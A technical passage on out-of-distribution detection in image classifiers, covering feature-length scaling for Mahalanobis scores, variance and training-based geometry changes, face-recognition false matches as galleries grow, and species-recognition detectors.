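Müller and Hein traced many failures of the Mahalanobis score to the lengths of feature vectors. They compared two transformers on NINCO, a set of unknown images checked to contain no ImageNet classes. A SwinV2 classified ImageNet more accurately than a ViT (87.1% against 84.5%), but it was worse at detecting the unknown images with the Mahalanobis score (an FPR95 of 58% against 31%).

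If features followed the Gaussian model behind the score, their lengths would vary little. The squared length of a feature vector from a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ averages

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu\rVert^2$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. With many dimensions, individual values stay close to this average. For 1,024 independent features with equal variances and a mean of zero, the standard deviation of the length is only about 2% of its average. The SwinV2's lengths varied much more than its fitted Gaussians predicted, while the ViT's behaved roughly as expected.

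Short feature vectors are a particular problem, and expanding the Mahalanobis score shows why:

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)=z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-2z^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

As $z$ shrinks towards zero, the first two terms vanish and the score approaches $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, whatever direction $z$ points in. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions, the detector accepts anything that scores below 124.3. If one class has $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c=50$, the detector accepts every sufficiently short vector. Adding classes makes it more likely that some class has a mean close enough to zero for this to happen.

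Müller and Hein observed this pattern in SwinV2, where inputs with short feature vectors got low scores whether they were known or unknown. Lengthening the feature vectors of unknown inputs improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. The pattern also explains some surprising failures on artificial images, such as plain black ones, which often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors.

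Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length:

$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

It does this to the training features before computing the class means and the covariance, and to each test input before computing its score. The network does not change.

Scaling also made the shared covariance fit individual classes better on the SwinV2, where a class's variance along a given direction typically differed from the shared variance by about 51% before scaling and 35% afterwards. For the ViT, the difference was about 22% both times. After scaling, the known images that the SwinV2's detector wrongly flagged came from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634, which suggests that the errors were less concentrated in classes that the covariance fitted badly.

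On 44 ImageNet networks, scaling lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the relative score's from 41.8% to 38.9%. The Mahalanobis score improved on 41 of the networks, and two of the three exceptions were ViTs whose feature lengths were not a problem before scaling. On NINCO, the SwinV2's FPR95 fell from 58% to 31%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with artificial images on each of three networks. The detector accepted at least 10% of the unknown images in 5, 10 and 14 of these tests before scaling, and in none afterward.

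Kim and Yoon tested the same method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the ResNet-18 architecture for both. Five of the six unknown datasets were also the same. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | 10 known classes | 100 known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 88.1% | 66.9% |
| Mahalanobis with unit-length features | 90.8% | 82.8% |
| kNN | 91.8% | 78.4% |
| Highest softmax probability | 89.9% | 78.7% |

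Scaling the features to unit length therefore avoided much of the plain Mahalanobis score's decline without removing any classes. The remaining decline was smaller than that of the softmax score, which does not use distances to class means.

Scaling could still help partly by relieving crowding. If variation in length makes classes overlap, removing that variation increases the distances between classes relative to their spread, and in the earlier calculations this ratio determined how much extra classes matter. But scaling also helps considerably with only 10 classes, where it lowered Kim and Yoon's FPR95 by 17 points.

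### How much to scale

Making all lengths equal is not always best. Janiak and colleagues replaced it with an adjustable version:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta}$$

The direction stays the same, and the new length is $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. For two vectors of lengths 4 and 16, $\beta=0$ changes nothing. With $\beta=0.5$, the lengths become 2 and 4, so the longer vector is twice as long as the shorter one instead of four times. With $\beta=1$, both have length 1. With $\beta=2$, the lengths become 1/4 and 1/16, so the longer vector becomes the shorter one. A negative $\beta$ increases the original difference in length.

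In the 2025 version, they tried values of $\beta$ from −2 to 3 and found that the best one varied widely between networks and between unknown datasets. They trained a regression model to predict the best value from measurements of the known features, and tested it on each unknown dataset after training it only on the others. The predictions explained 25% of the variation in the best $\beta$ for the plain score and 47% for the relative score.

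Although imperfect, these predictions lowered the average FPR95 across 15 networks. For the plain score, it was 41.5% without scaling, 39.2% with unit-length features and 37.5% with the predicted $\beta$. Choosing the best $\beta$ with hindsight gave 35.8%. The relative score improved less, from 37.5% without scaling to 36.1% with the predicted $\beta$.

The 2026 version chooses $\beta$ without unknown images. It applies each candidate value to the known features, recomputes $m(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|$, and selects the value with the best product. Janiak and colleagues report that this usually works better than leaving the features unchanged or giving them unit length. This is stronger evidence for the product than the correlation between networks, because the network stays the same and only its feature lengths change. However, changing the lengths alters the shape of the classes, the distances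 between their means and the positions of unknown inputs together, so it does not isolate the effect of moving classes apart.

### Using the distances to all classes

The Mahalanobis score uses only the distance to the nearest class and discards the others. Kim and Yoon's method, MahaVar, also uses the variance of an input's distances across all classes. They observed that a known image is usually much closer to one class than to the rest, while an unknown image's distances differ less from one another. Written so that a higher score means less familiar, MahaVar computes

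$$S_{\text{MahaVar}}(\hat z)=\min_c d_c(\hat z)-\alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c\big[d_c(\hat z)\big]$$

where $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, computed with unit-length features, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance.

Suppose a known input has squared distances of 1, 9, 9 and 9 to four classes, and an unknown input has squared distances of 4, 8, 9 and 9. The variances of these distances are 12 and 4.25. With $\alpha=0.1$, the inputs' scores are −0.2 and about 3.6, so the difference between the scores grows from 3 without the variance term to about 3.8 with it.

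In theory, the variance measures whether an input lies in the directions that the class means use. Kim and Yoon prove this for class means that form a regular simplex, the evenly spaced arrangement that neural collapse produces. They use ordinary squared distances, and measure features from the overall average before scaling them to length one:

1. If each class mean has length $R$, the squared distance to class $c$ is $1+R^2-2\,\hat z\cdot\mu_c$. Only the last term differs between classes.
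2. The class means of a simplex add up to zero, so the terms $\hat z\cdot\mu_c$ average zero, and their variance is the average of their squares.
3. This average depends only on $\rho$, the share of the input's squared length that lies in the directions spanned by the class means. The variance is therefore
$$\operatorname{Var}_c\big[\lVert\hat z-\mu_c\rVert^2\big]=\frac{4R^2\rho}{C-1}$$
where $C$ is the number of classes.

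A known input that lies entirely in those directions has $\rho=1$. An unknown input that lies partly outside them has a lower variance, even if its nearest class is equally close. The variance term should therefore work much like the detectors that use directions the classes leave empty, and it should stop helping detection when the class means span the whole space. It also cannot help detect an unknown input that lies near a class mean and entirely within the directions the classes use.

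Kim and Yoon also proved that the variance of any known input exceeds that of an unknown input whose cosine with every class mean is small enough. For fully collapsed classes with means of length one, the limit on the cosine is $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, which is 0.33 for 10 classes, 0.10 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. In a 2,048-dimensional space, even a random direction has a cosine of about 0.07 with the nearest of 1,000 class directions, so this guarantee would rarely apply. The variance can still be useful when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes, $\rho$ was higher on average for known inputs than for unknown ones.

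On ImageNet, adding the variance raised the average AUROC of three networks from 87.8% to 88.6%. The variance was a poor detector on its own, with an AUROC of 60%. Its benefit also varied between the networks:

| Network | Feature dimensions | Directions left empty by 1,000 class means | AUROC gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,049 | 1.2 points |
| Swin-B | 1,024 | 25 | 1.2 points |
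| ViT-B | 768 | 0 | 0.3 points |

Kim and Yoon conclude that the method works best when there are at least about as many dimensions as classes. The ViT-B result fits this, but Swin-B gained as much as ResNet-50 despite having far fewer empty directions. If empty directions alone explained the gains, Swin-B's should have been closer to ViT-B's. The networks also differ in architecture and training, so three are too few to establish the cause.

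The results on textures do not fit the theory well either. Texture features lie farther outside the main directions of ImageNet features than those of other unknown datasets, so the variance should help most with textures. Instead, the FPR95 on textures rose from 35.3% to 35.8%. On photographs of plants and animals, it fell from 22% to 16%. The Mahalanobis score may already make good use of the relevant directions for textures, leaving the variance little to add.

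### Tightening classes during training

Centre loss makes classes more compact by penalising the distance between each training example and the centre of its class. Up to constants, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\sum_i\lVert z_i-c_{y_i}\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $c_{y_i}$ is the centre of example $i$'s class and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. If crowding occurs because classes take up too much space, this should improve detection.

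Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite for a ResNet-18 with the 10 classes of CIFAR-10. Centre loss made the classes more compact, raising the ratio of between-class to within-class distances from 2.5 to 7.5. It also raised classification accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%, but lowered the average AUROC on three unknown datasets from 94.8% to 93.7%.

The difference could be partly chance, because Ray trained the network without centre loss only once. Five runs with centre loss averaged an AUROC of 93.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and the best reached 94.5%. The evidence is stronger for one unknown dataset, a set of CIFAR-100 images with no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10. On these images, the five runs averaged 89.3% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, while the single run without centre loss reached 90.8%.

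Ray's detector also combines the Mahalanobis score with the highest cosine similarity to a class mean and the uncertainty of the classifier's output. These are the inputs to a small network that Ray trained to tell known images from house numbers and random noise. Centre loss could have made any of the three inputs less useful, so the result does not establish that centre loss harmed the Mahalanobis score.

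Ray suggests two explanations. Centre loss may bring the clusters closer together, leaving less room for unknown inputs between them, or it may make the covariance matrix harder to invert reliably. The first explanation is incomplete because the Mahalanobis score does not depend on the scale of the feature space. If all distances halve, the variances fall to a quarter and the score stays the same. The known classes also moved farther apart relative to their spread. Crowding would therefore get worse only if unknown inputs moved closer to the class means by a larger factor than the spread shrank.

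### Why tightening can help or harm

Tightening classes can help detection in one experiment and harm it in another because the loss acts only on known examples and does not keep unknown inputs away from the class centres.

Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two dimensions, and an unknown input lies 5 units from its mean. A detector that accepts 95% of the class accepts anything within about 2.4 standard deviations of the mean, so it flags the input. Training then reduces the class's standard deviation to 0.5. If the unknown input stays where it was, it is now 10 standard deviations away and easier to detect. If training also moves it to within 1 unit of the mean, it is at most 2 standard deviations away and the detector accepts it.

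The second outcome is most likely for unknown inputs that resemble known ones. A network that learns to give all dogs nearly the same features may do so by ignoring ear shape or fur colour. If those traits also helped distinguish foxes from dogs, the features of foxes will move towards the dog mean too. Tightening is safer when it removes variation unrelated to whether an input is known, such as variation in lighting.

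Xia and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, described earlier, had the favourable outcome. Their network, known classes and unknown images all differ from Ray's, so both results can be correct. Neither study varied the number of known classes.

Scaling features to unit length also removes variation, but it treats known and unknown inputs the same way and leaves their directions unchanged. It helps if differences in length are mostly noise, and can hurt if they contain useful information. A training loss can also change directions, so it can bring unknown inputs close to a known class in more ways.

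### Spreading class means on a sphere

Ming and colleagues introduced CIDER in 2023. Müller and Hein describe it as a contrastive method, meaning that it learns by comparing examples as well as by assigning labels. It places features on a sphere, uses a "dispersion" loss during training to separate the classes, and detects unknown inputs with kNN.

A dispersion loss penalises class directions for pointing the same way. With class means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C$ of length one, a common form is

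$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ln\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c'\neq c}e^{\mu_c\cdot\mu_{c'}/\tau}\right)$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the loss concentrate on the closest pairs. If all the means are at right angles, every product $\mu_c\cdot\mu_{c'}$ is zero and so is the loss. The simplex lowers it to $-1/((C-1)\tau)$. With $\tau=0.1$, that is about −1.1 for 10 classes but only −0.1 for 100.

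Once the class means are at right angles, spreading them further helps less as the number of classes grows. A dispersion loss is more useful if ordinary training leaves some means much closer together than necessary, as it might with similar dog breeds. But forcing apart classes that look alike can reduce classification accuracy, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs.

Contrastive training changes much more than the spacing of classes, so better detection does not show that dispersion was responsible. Müller and Hein report results for an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with a different contrastive method, both with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The contrastive network had a much lower FPR95 both with kNN (47% against 68%) and with the softmax score (54% against 72%). The softmax score does not measure distances, so the contrastive network's advantage probably did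 not come only from wider spacing between classes.

The plain Mahalanobis score, by contrast, was almost useless on the contrastive network, with an FPR95 of 95.5%. Scaling the features to unit length reduced this to 44.5%, probably because contrastive methods usually compare directions, so training does little to control the lengths of the underlying features. A detector that includes length may therefore fail even when the network separates its classes well by angle.

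### Training with fewer dimensions per class

Ghosal and colleagues altered the geometry in another way, by training each class to depend on only some of the feature dimensions. An ordinary classifier multiplies every feature by a class-specific weight and adds up the results. Their network adds up only the $s$ largest results for each class:

$$f_c(x)=\max_{R\in\{0,1\}^m,\ \lVert R\rVert_1=s}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}R_i\,w_{c,i}\,h_i(x)$$

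Here $m$ is the number of features, $h_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$, $w_{c,i}$ is its weight for class $c$, and $R$ selects which features are included in the sum. If the weighted features for "dog" are 5, 3, 1 and −2, an ordinary classifier adds all four and outputs 7. With $s=2$, the network adds only the two largest, 5 and 3, and outputs 8. After training, the detector computes an ordinary kNN score on the resulting features.

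The motivation is that irrelevant dimensions can hide differences in distance. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the estimated difference in density between familiar and unfamiliar regions is at least the true difference minus an error of order

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $k$ is the number of neighbours. The first term grows with the number of dimensions. But with $k=20$ and $N=50{,}000$, it is already 0.91 for 86 dimensions and rises only to 0.98 for 342, the full width of their network. The theorem therefore does not explain a large benefit from using a quarter of the dimensions, unless the effective dimension falls much further than the nominal one.

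With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the method lowered the average FPR95 of kNN from 47% to 31%. Selecting dimensions at random gave 42%, and selecting the least relevant ones gave 64%, so the choice of dimensions matters more than their number. Using a quarter of the dimensions worked best. Detection was worse with only 5%, presumably because the network lost information that distinguishes known from unknown images.

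### Whether the gains grow with the number of classes

If a change to the geometry works by relieving crowding, it should help more when there are more classes. Three of these methods have results for different numbers of classes. The table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced FPR95.

| Change | Detector | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-length features | Mahalanobis | 16.9 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
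| Adding the variance across classes | Mahalanobis with unit-length features | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Fewer dimensions per class | kNN | 3.5 | 16.0 | – |
| Fewer dimensions per class | Mahalanobis | 9.9 | 1.9 | – |

The first two rows come from Kim and Yoon and the others from Ghosal and colleagues. Only the kNN row shows a large increase from 10 to 100 classes. Training with fewer dimensions showed the opposite pattern with the Mahalanobis score, even though the networks and unknown datasets were the same. If this training mainly relieved crowding, both detectors should benefit more with 100 classes. But the two scores respond differently to changes in the covariance, so the Mahalanobis score might not reflect a benefit.

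Ghosal and colleagues also tested the kNN version on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and found an improvement on every unknown dataset. This shows that the method works on larger images, but the comparison is still limited to at most 100 classes.

In Müller and Hein's experiments, unit-length features lowered the FPR95 by an average of 8.4 points over eight CIFAR-100 networks and 7.6 points over 44 ImageNet networks. These averages do not support their description of the benefit as smaller on CIFAR-100. The two groups contain different networks, but architectures that appear in both show a similar pattern. The FPR95 of a small SwinV2 fell by 14.1 points with 100 classes and 13.5 with 1,000, and that of a small DeiT3 fell by 10.3 and 7.8.

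Even if the gain grew steadily with the number of classes, that would not be enough to identify crowding as the cause. Detection is usually worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which leaves more room for improvement whatever the cause. In the kNN row, the FPR95 before the change was 47% with 100 classes and 19% with 10, so no method could have lowered it by more than 19 points with 10 classes. A better test would train networks on different numbers of classes under the controls described earlier, and measure the distance from unknown inputs to their nearest class before and after the change.

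### Reserving space for future classes

An engineer could also plan the geometry for classes that the network has not learned yet. For example, they could choose 100 evenly spaced directions in advance, train the first 10 classes to use ten of them, and assign the others as new classes arrive. The old class means would then not have to move. Ray cites a related method, analytic neural collapse (Momeni, Xiao and Liu, 2026), which creates a structured feature geometry for OOD detection in continual learning.

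In a wide feature space, reserving directions for future classes barely reduces the distance between class means. For example, the means of a 100-class simplex are nearly as far apart as those of a 10-class simplex. But training must also move each new class to its reserved direction, which is impossible if the network is frozen. A new class may also share so many features with an old one that separating them requires substantial changes to the network.

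A reserved direction could help detection until a new class uses it. The detector can flag an unknown input that lands near that direction because no known class has its mean there. Once a new class takes the direction, the detector has to accept inputs near it, including unknown ones that resemble the new class. Reserving space can therefore keep old classes from drifting or being pushed together, but it does not prevent crowding around the new classes.

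## Systems whose class lists grow in use

A face-recognition system can have millions of classes and still reject nearly all strangers. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) tested commercial algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with 12 million people enrolled. At a threshold that let one stranger in a thousand match somebody, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people. The softmax detector in the earlier ImageNet experiment had only 1,000 classes and accepted 77% of unknown images. However, a larger set of enrolled people contains more twins, relatives and other look-alikes of people who aren't enrolled, and a stricter threshold does little to prevent the resulting false matches.

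### Searching a gallery of faces

Each enrolled person is a class, often represented by a single photograph. The software converts the photograph into a feature vector, which the industry calls a template. To search, it compares the template of a new photograph with those in the gallery and reports a match if the highest similarity reaches a threshold $T$. Otherwise, it treats the person as not enrolled. In its simplest form, this is the nearest-neighbour rule with $k=1$, using similarity instead of distance. Developers do not disclose how their algorithms work, so some may do more.

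Enrolling someone adds a template but does not retrain the network, so the gallery grows like the class list of a frozen network. NIST also withholds its photographs from developers, so enrolled people and strangers should be equally new to the software. Many of the earlier experiments lacked this safeguard, so their pre-trained networks may have already learned the supposedly unknown classes.

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of strangers whom the system matches to at least one enrolled person:

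$$\text{FPIR}(N,T)=\frac{\text{searches for strangers with a candidate scoring at least }T}{\text{all searches for strangers}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people enrolled. A stranger who matches five people counts once. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of enrolled people whom the system fails to find, including failures caused by bad photographs or software crashes. FPR95 is roughly the FPIR at the threshold where the FNIR is 5%. For the two best algorithms, FPR95 was therefore about 0.1% or lower with 12 million classes.

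Face recognition networks have a large advantage over ordinary image classifiers because developers train them to tell people apart in general, rather than to recognise a fixed list of people. Grother and colleagues mention training sets with around ten million people. A stranger's face differs from enrolled faces in the same ways that they differ from one another, and the network has learned to measure those differences. Nothing comparable in an ImageNet classifier's training teaches it to separate an unknown plant from the plants it knows.

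The space also has an ordinary number of dimensions. The more accurate algorithms had templates of 256 bytes to about 2 kilobytes, or 64 to roughly 500 dimensions at four bytes per number. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that 512 dimensions have room for a great many identities.

The test conditions also made the task easier. Most of the photographs were police mugshots of cooperative subjects, taken from the front. Error rates often exceeded 20%, even for the more accurate algorithms, on kiosk photographs of travellers looking down at a screen.

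### Growth at a fixed threshold

If a system compares a stranger with each enrolled person independently, the earlier formula for acceptance by any of $K$ classes applies. The chance of acceptance per class is the false match rate, the probability that photographs of two different people match. While the FPIR is small, it is roughly this rate multiplied by $N$, so it grows in proportion to the gallery's size. Grother and colleagues describe this linear growth as the typical case. The miss rate stays constant in this model, because enrolling other people does not change how similar two photographs of the same person are.

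Such a large gallery only works if the false match rate is tiny. Grother and colleagues searched for about 331,000 strangers among 12 million people, making almost 4 trillion comparisons. At an FPIR of 0.25%, about 828 of these searches returned a false match, or roughly one per 5 billion comparisons. At the same threshold, the formula gives a false match for one stranger in 7,500 with 640,000 people enrolled, one in 400 with 12 million and one in 50 with 100 million.

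Only the figure for 12 million is based on a measurement, and it agrees with the formula because the calculation started from that figure. The others are predictions, and testing them would require measuring each algorithm's FPIR at several gallery sizes with the threshold fixed.

Even if the measurements fell on a straight line, they would not show that chance caused the false matches, because false matches caused by resemblance also grow linearly, at least until the gallery covers much of the population. Suppose a stranger has a twin in the population and the gallery is a random sample of it. Doubling the gallery doubles the probability that it includes the twin. Tightening the threshold is more informative than enlarging the gallery, since a stricter threshold removes chance matches much more easily than it removes twins.

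### Stricter thresholds and adjusted scores

Operators usually adjust the threshold, because someone has to spend time on every false match. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and whose staff can review ten cases an hour. It might set the threshold for an FPIR of 2.4%, which produces 240 cases a day, or 24 hours of work. If the gallery doubled and the threshold stayed the same, the office would have nearly twice as many cases to review. It could avoid the extra work by raising the threshold, but the system would then miss more people who are enrolled.

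This cost was usually small in the NIST tests. Grother and colleagues compared miss rates at a constant FPIR of 1% for galleries of 640,000 to 12 million people. For every algorithm shown, enlarging the gallery raised the miss rate considerably less than letting up to 18 years pass between the two photographs. The miss rate generally followed a power law,

$$\text{FNIR}\approx a\,N^b$$

with $b$ often far below 1. If $b$ were 0.1, for example, going from 640,000 to 12 million people would increase misses by about a third, although the gallery would be almost 19 times as large.

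The power law broke down at the strictest thresholds. With 12 million people enrolled, the miss rates of the two most accurate algorithms rose little as the threshold tightened, until it allowed a false match for only about one stranger in 400. They rose quickly at stricter thresholds. When the threshold allowed a false match for one stranger in a thousand, all the other leading algorithms in the comparison missed more than 8% of enrolled people.

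Some algorithms adjust their similarity scores to the size of the gallery, so that the operator doesn't have to raise the threshold. For example, an algorithm might subtract 0.1 from every score for each tenfold increase in the gallery beyond 100,000 people. If the threshold is 0.6, an old photograph with a raw score of 0.65 would match in a gallery of 100,000. In a gallery of 10 million, its adjusted score would be 0.45, and the system would miss the match. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would have had the same effect.

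Such an adjustment can hold the FPIR steady, but it makes the miss rate depend on the gallery. Grother and colleagues point out that the simple model, which assumes the same miss rate at a given threshold for every gallery size, then no longer applies. The same problem arises in iris recognition, where NIST warns that scores are not truly one-to-one if the software normalises them when people enrol.

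An adjusted system could therefore seem unaffected by crowding if researchers measured only false matches. They would also need to check whether the system had become worse at finding enrolled people.

### Twins and people enrolled twice

NIST's test with twins shows how much a single added class can raise the risk of a false match. Grother and colleagues enrolled 640,000 mugshots, added a photograph of one twin, and searched for both twins. With a typical algorithm, the unenrolled twin usually scored lower than the enrolled one, but very often still passed a threshold that only one in a thousand strangers passed. Fraternal twins sometimes scored below the threshold, including most pairs of different sex. For an unenrolled person with an identical twin, enrolling that twin raises the risk of a false match far more than enrolling the other 640,000 people.

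Identical twins are common enough to affect the overall FPIR. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, Grother (2026) put the share of people in the United States who are identical twins at 0.7%. A gallery of 12 million covers about 3.5% of the country's population. If people enrolled at random, about 0.025% of those not enrolled would have an identical twin in the gallery. With the threshold set for an FPIR of 0.1%, these twins could account for a quarter of all false matches. In a gallery of 640,000, they would account for about 1%.

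Grother and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in misses at strict thresholds to very high scores from people the test treated as strangers. These included twins, people who happened to look alike, and people enrolled under two identities. The system was right to match people in the last group, but the test counted those matches as errors.

To look for such cases, the NIST team collected 1,839 pairs of photographs that were recorded as different people but that three algorithms scored as most similar. They found it very difficult to tell by eye whether a pair showed twins, unrelated look-alikes or one person with two records. They removed only 57 clear mistakes, such as tattoos of faces and portraits on T-shirts, and did not correct the published rates. Even a carefully run test may therefore overstate how often the software accepts strangers. An ordinary operator knows even less about this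 rate, because nobody checks the true identity of most people who pass through a system.

Better software has not removed these high scores. In a 2026 talk, Grother still showed them mixed with the scores of genuine matches in a gallery of 12 million people, and attributed them to twins, siblings and errors in the records. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier of this software, announced in August that it ranked first in NIST's latest mugshot searches, which again included a gallery of 12 million. It also reported more than 40% fewer errors on border-crossing photographs than with its 2025 submission. These are the company's claims about its own product, and they compare versions of the software rather than gallery sizes.

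### Which people join the gallery

The formula for independent classes uses one average false match rate, but the rate depends heavily on who is being compared. Grother's talk includes results for men aged 20 to 35, from one algorithm at one threshold. Two different men born in Poland matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana matched about once in 1,550. A man born in Poland and a man born in Ghana matched at most about once in a million.

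Suppose an operator adds 1,000 men to the gallery, each as a new class, and a man born in Ghana is not enrolled. If the new men were all born in Poland, the chance of falsely matching him to one of them would be at most about 0.1%. If they were all born in Ghana, it would be about 48%. Both figures assume independent comparisons at the threshold in Grother's example, which is far too lenient for a large gallery.

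Crowding can therefore be severe for one group of strangers while the average FPIR remains low. An operator who uses a threshold set on a mixed population but enrols mainly one group could see many more false matches than the formula predicts from the average.

Poor photographs can have a similar effect. Grother shows that very low-resolution images of different people can have high similarity scores, and that false matches also become more common as faces turn away from the camera. The network can give two degraded images similar features because both lack the detail that distinguishes people, so a degraded image may lie close to an enrolled face of someone else. If a system enrolls many poor photographs, other poor photographs could lie near them in feature space, whoever they show.

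### Recognising species

Species recognition is closer to ordinary image classification, and its detectors are much less reliable. Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues (*COOD*, 2024) tested three classifiers of animals, plants and fungi. One sorted European field photographs into 8 broad groups, another recognised 972 kinds of vertebrate found in Norway, and the third covered 8,142 species from the iNaturalist 2018 dataset. New species are a routine problem for such systems because databases are incomplete and species differ from region to region. Known species also differ in how well they are covered, with many photographs of some and very few of others.

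The COOD detector combines 19 measures with a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees. Some measures are familiar, such as the softmax probability and the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, while others use the biological hierarchy. One of these compares the network's answer with the answer suggested by the nearest training images. A disagreement between a plant and a bird is stronger evidence that the image is out of distribution than a disagreement between two closely related birds.

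Another measure addresses a weakness of plain distances in a crowded space. It multiplies the distance to the nearest neighbour, $r_1$, by a factor that depends on how mixed the neighbours' classes are:

$$S(x)=r_1\,(1+H),\qquad H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the 30 nearest neighbours that belong to class $c$. If all 30 belong to one species, $H$ is zero and the distance does not change. If they are split evenly among three species, $H$ is 1.1 and the score more than doubles. An unknown animal that lands between several known species can therefore look unfamiliar even though it is close to all of them. As with the kNN score, the drawback is that members of a known species with too few stored photographs may also look unfamiliar.

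Hogeweg and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of the known images that the network classified correctly. The table gives the share of unknown images detected.

| Known classes | Unknown images | COOD | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 broad groups | ImageNet pictures without organisms | 86% | 19% |
| 972 Norwegian vertebrates | ImageNet pictures without organisms | 95% | 55% |
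| 8,142 species | ImageNet pictures without organisms | 83% | 54% |
| 972 Norwegian vertebrates | Norwegian organisms other than vertebrates | 91% | 58% |
| 972 Norwegian vertebrates | Vertebrates not found in Norway | 66% | 29% |

COOD missed about a third of the unfamiliar vertebrates, which are the unknowns most like the known classes. That result comes from only 230 test photographs, so it could be off by about 6 points in either direction. The detector also rejected many known images that the network had misclassified. With those included, it flagged about 4% of all known vertebrate images, rather than 1%.

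On the pictures without organisms, both scores worked better with 972 classes than with 8, so detection did not get steadily worse as the class list grew. The two classifiers used the same kind of network and similar field photographs, but the 8 groups ranged from fungi to flies, while the 972 classes were all vertebrates. Hogeweg and colleagues suggest that the broad classes include more images that resemble ImageNet pictures. This fits the earlier finding from CLIP distances that the range of objects a class list covers can matter more than the number of labels.

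The classifier with 8,142 classes had a lower detection rate, but this may have little to do with having eight times as many classes. It also used an older network and got only about 60% of known images right, compared with 86% for the Norwegian vertebrates.

The measures that contributed most to COOD changed with the class list. With 8 groups, the two most important were distances weighted by the mix of neighbouring classes. With 972 and 8,142 classes, the most important was a softmax probability adjusted to reduce overconfidence. Distances may be less informative in a more crowded space, but these results can't establish that, because the three classifiers differ in too many ways and a measure's importance within the combination also depends on how much it overlaps with the other 18.

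COOD also relies on training data that a system in the field may lack. Hogeweg and colleagues trained the random forest on examples of unknown images from the same collections as the test images. To do the same for new species, an operator would need photographs that experts had confirmed as new. Such photographs are scarce because closely related species look so alike that labelling them takes specialist knowledge. Users of an identification app usually cannot say which of their pictures the system should have rejected.

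If an expert identifies a new species and the developers add it to the classifier, the random forest may also need retraining. Photographs of that species that were examples of the unknown before the update become examples of the known. The new class also changes other images' neighbours, and therefore several of the 19 measures. Hogeweg and colleagues compared fixed class lists, so their results do not show how well an existing detector would perform after such an update.

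### Deliberate evasion

An attacker can make small changes to an unknown input so that a distance detector accepts it as known. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested this on a large vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown. The altered images lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 98% to 41%, that of the relative score from 97% to 72%, and that of the confidence score from 94% to 27%. An AUROC below 50% is worse than guessing. Fort always used 100 known classes, so the study did not test whether a longer class list would make evasion easier.
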